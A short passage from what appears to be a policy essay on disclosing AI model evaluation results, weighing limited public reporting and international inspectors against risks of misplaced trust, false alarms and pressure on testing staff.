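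A detailed report might teach others how to misuse a model or reveal a company's methods to its competitors. Staff could publish only the model's name, the threshold and the result, and give the full evidence to a small group of inspectors from several countries. But outsiders would still have to take the result on trust, and even a one-line warning that later proved wrong could cause alarm. People would also have more reason to bribe or threaten staff who could publish on their own authority. The World Bank's experience suggests that short contracts would make this worse, so the safeguard would require secure jobs for the people who run the tests.
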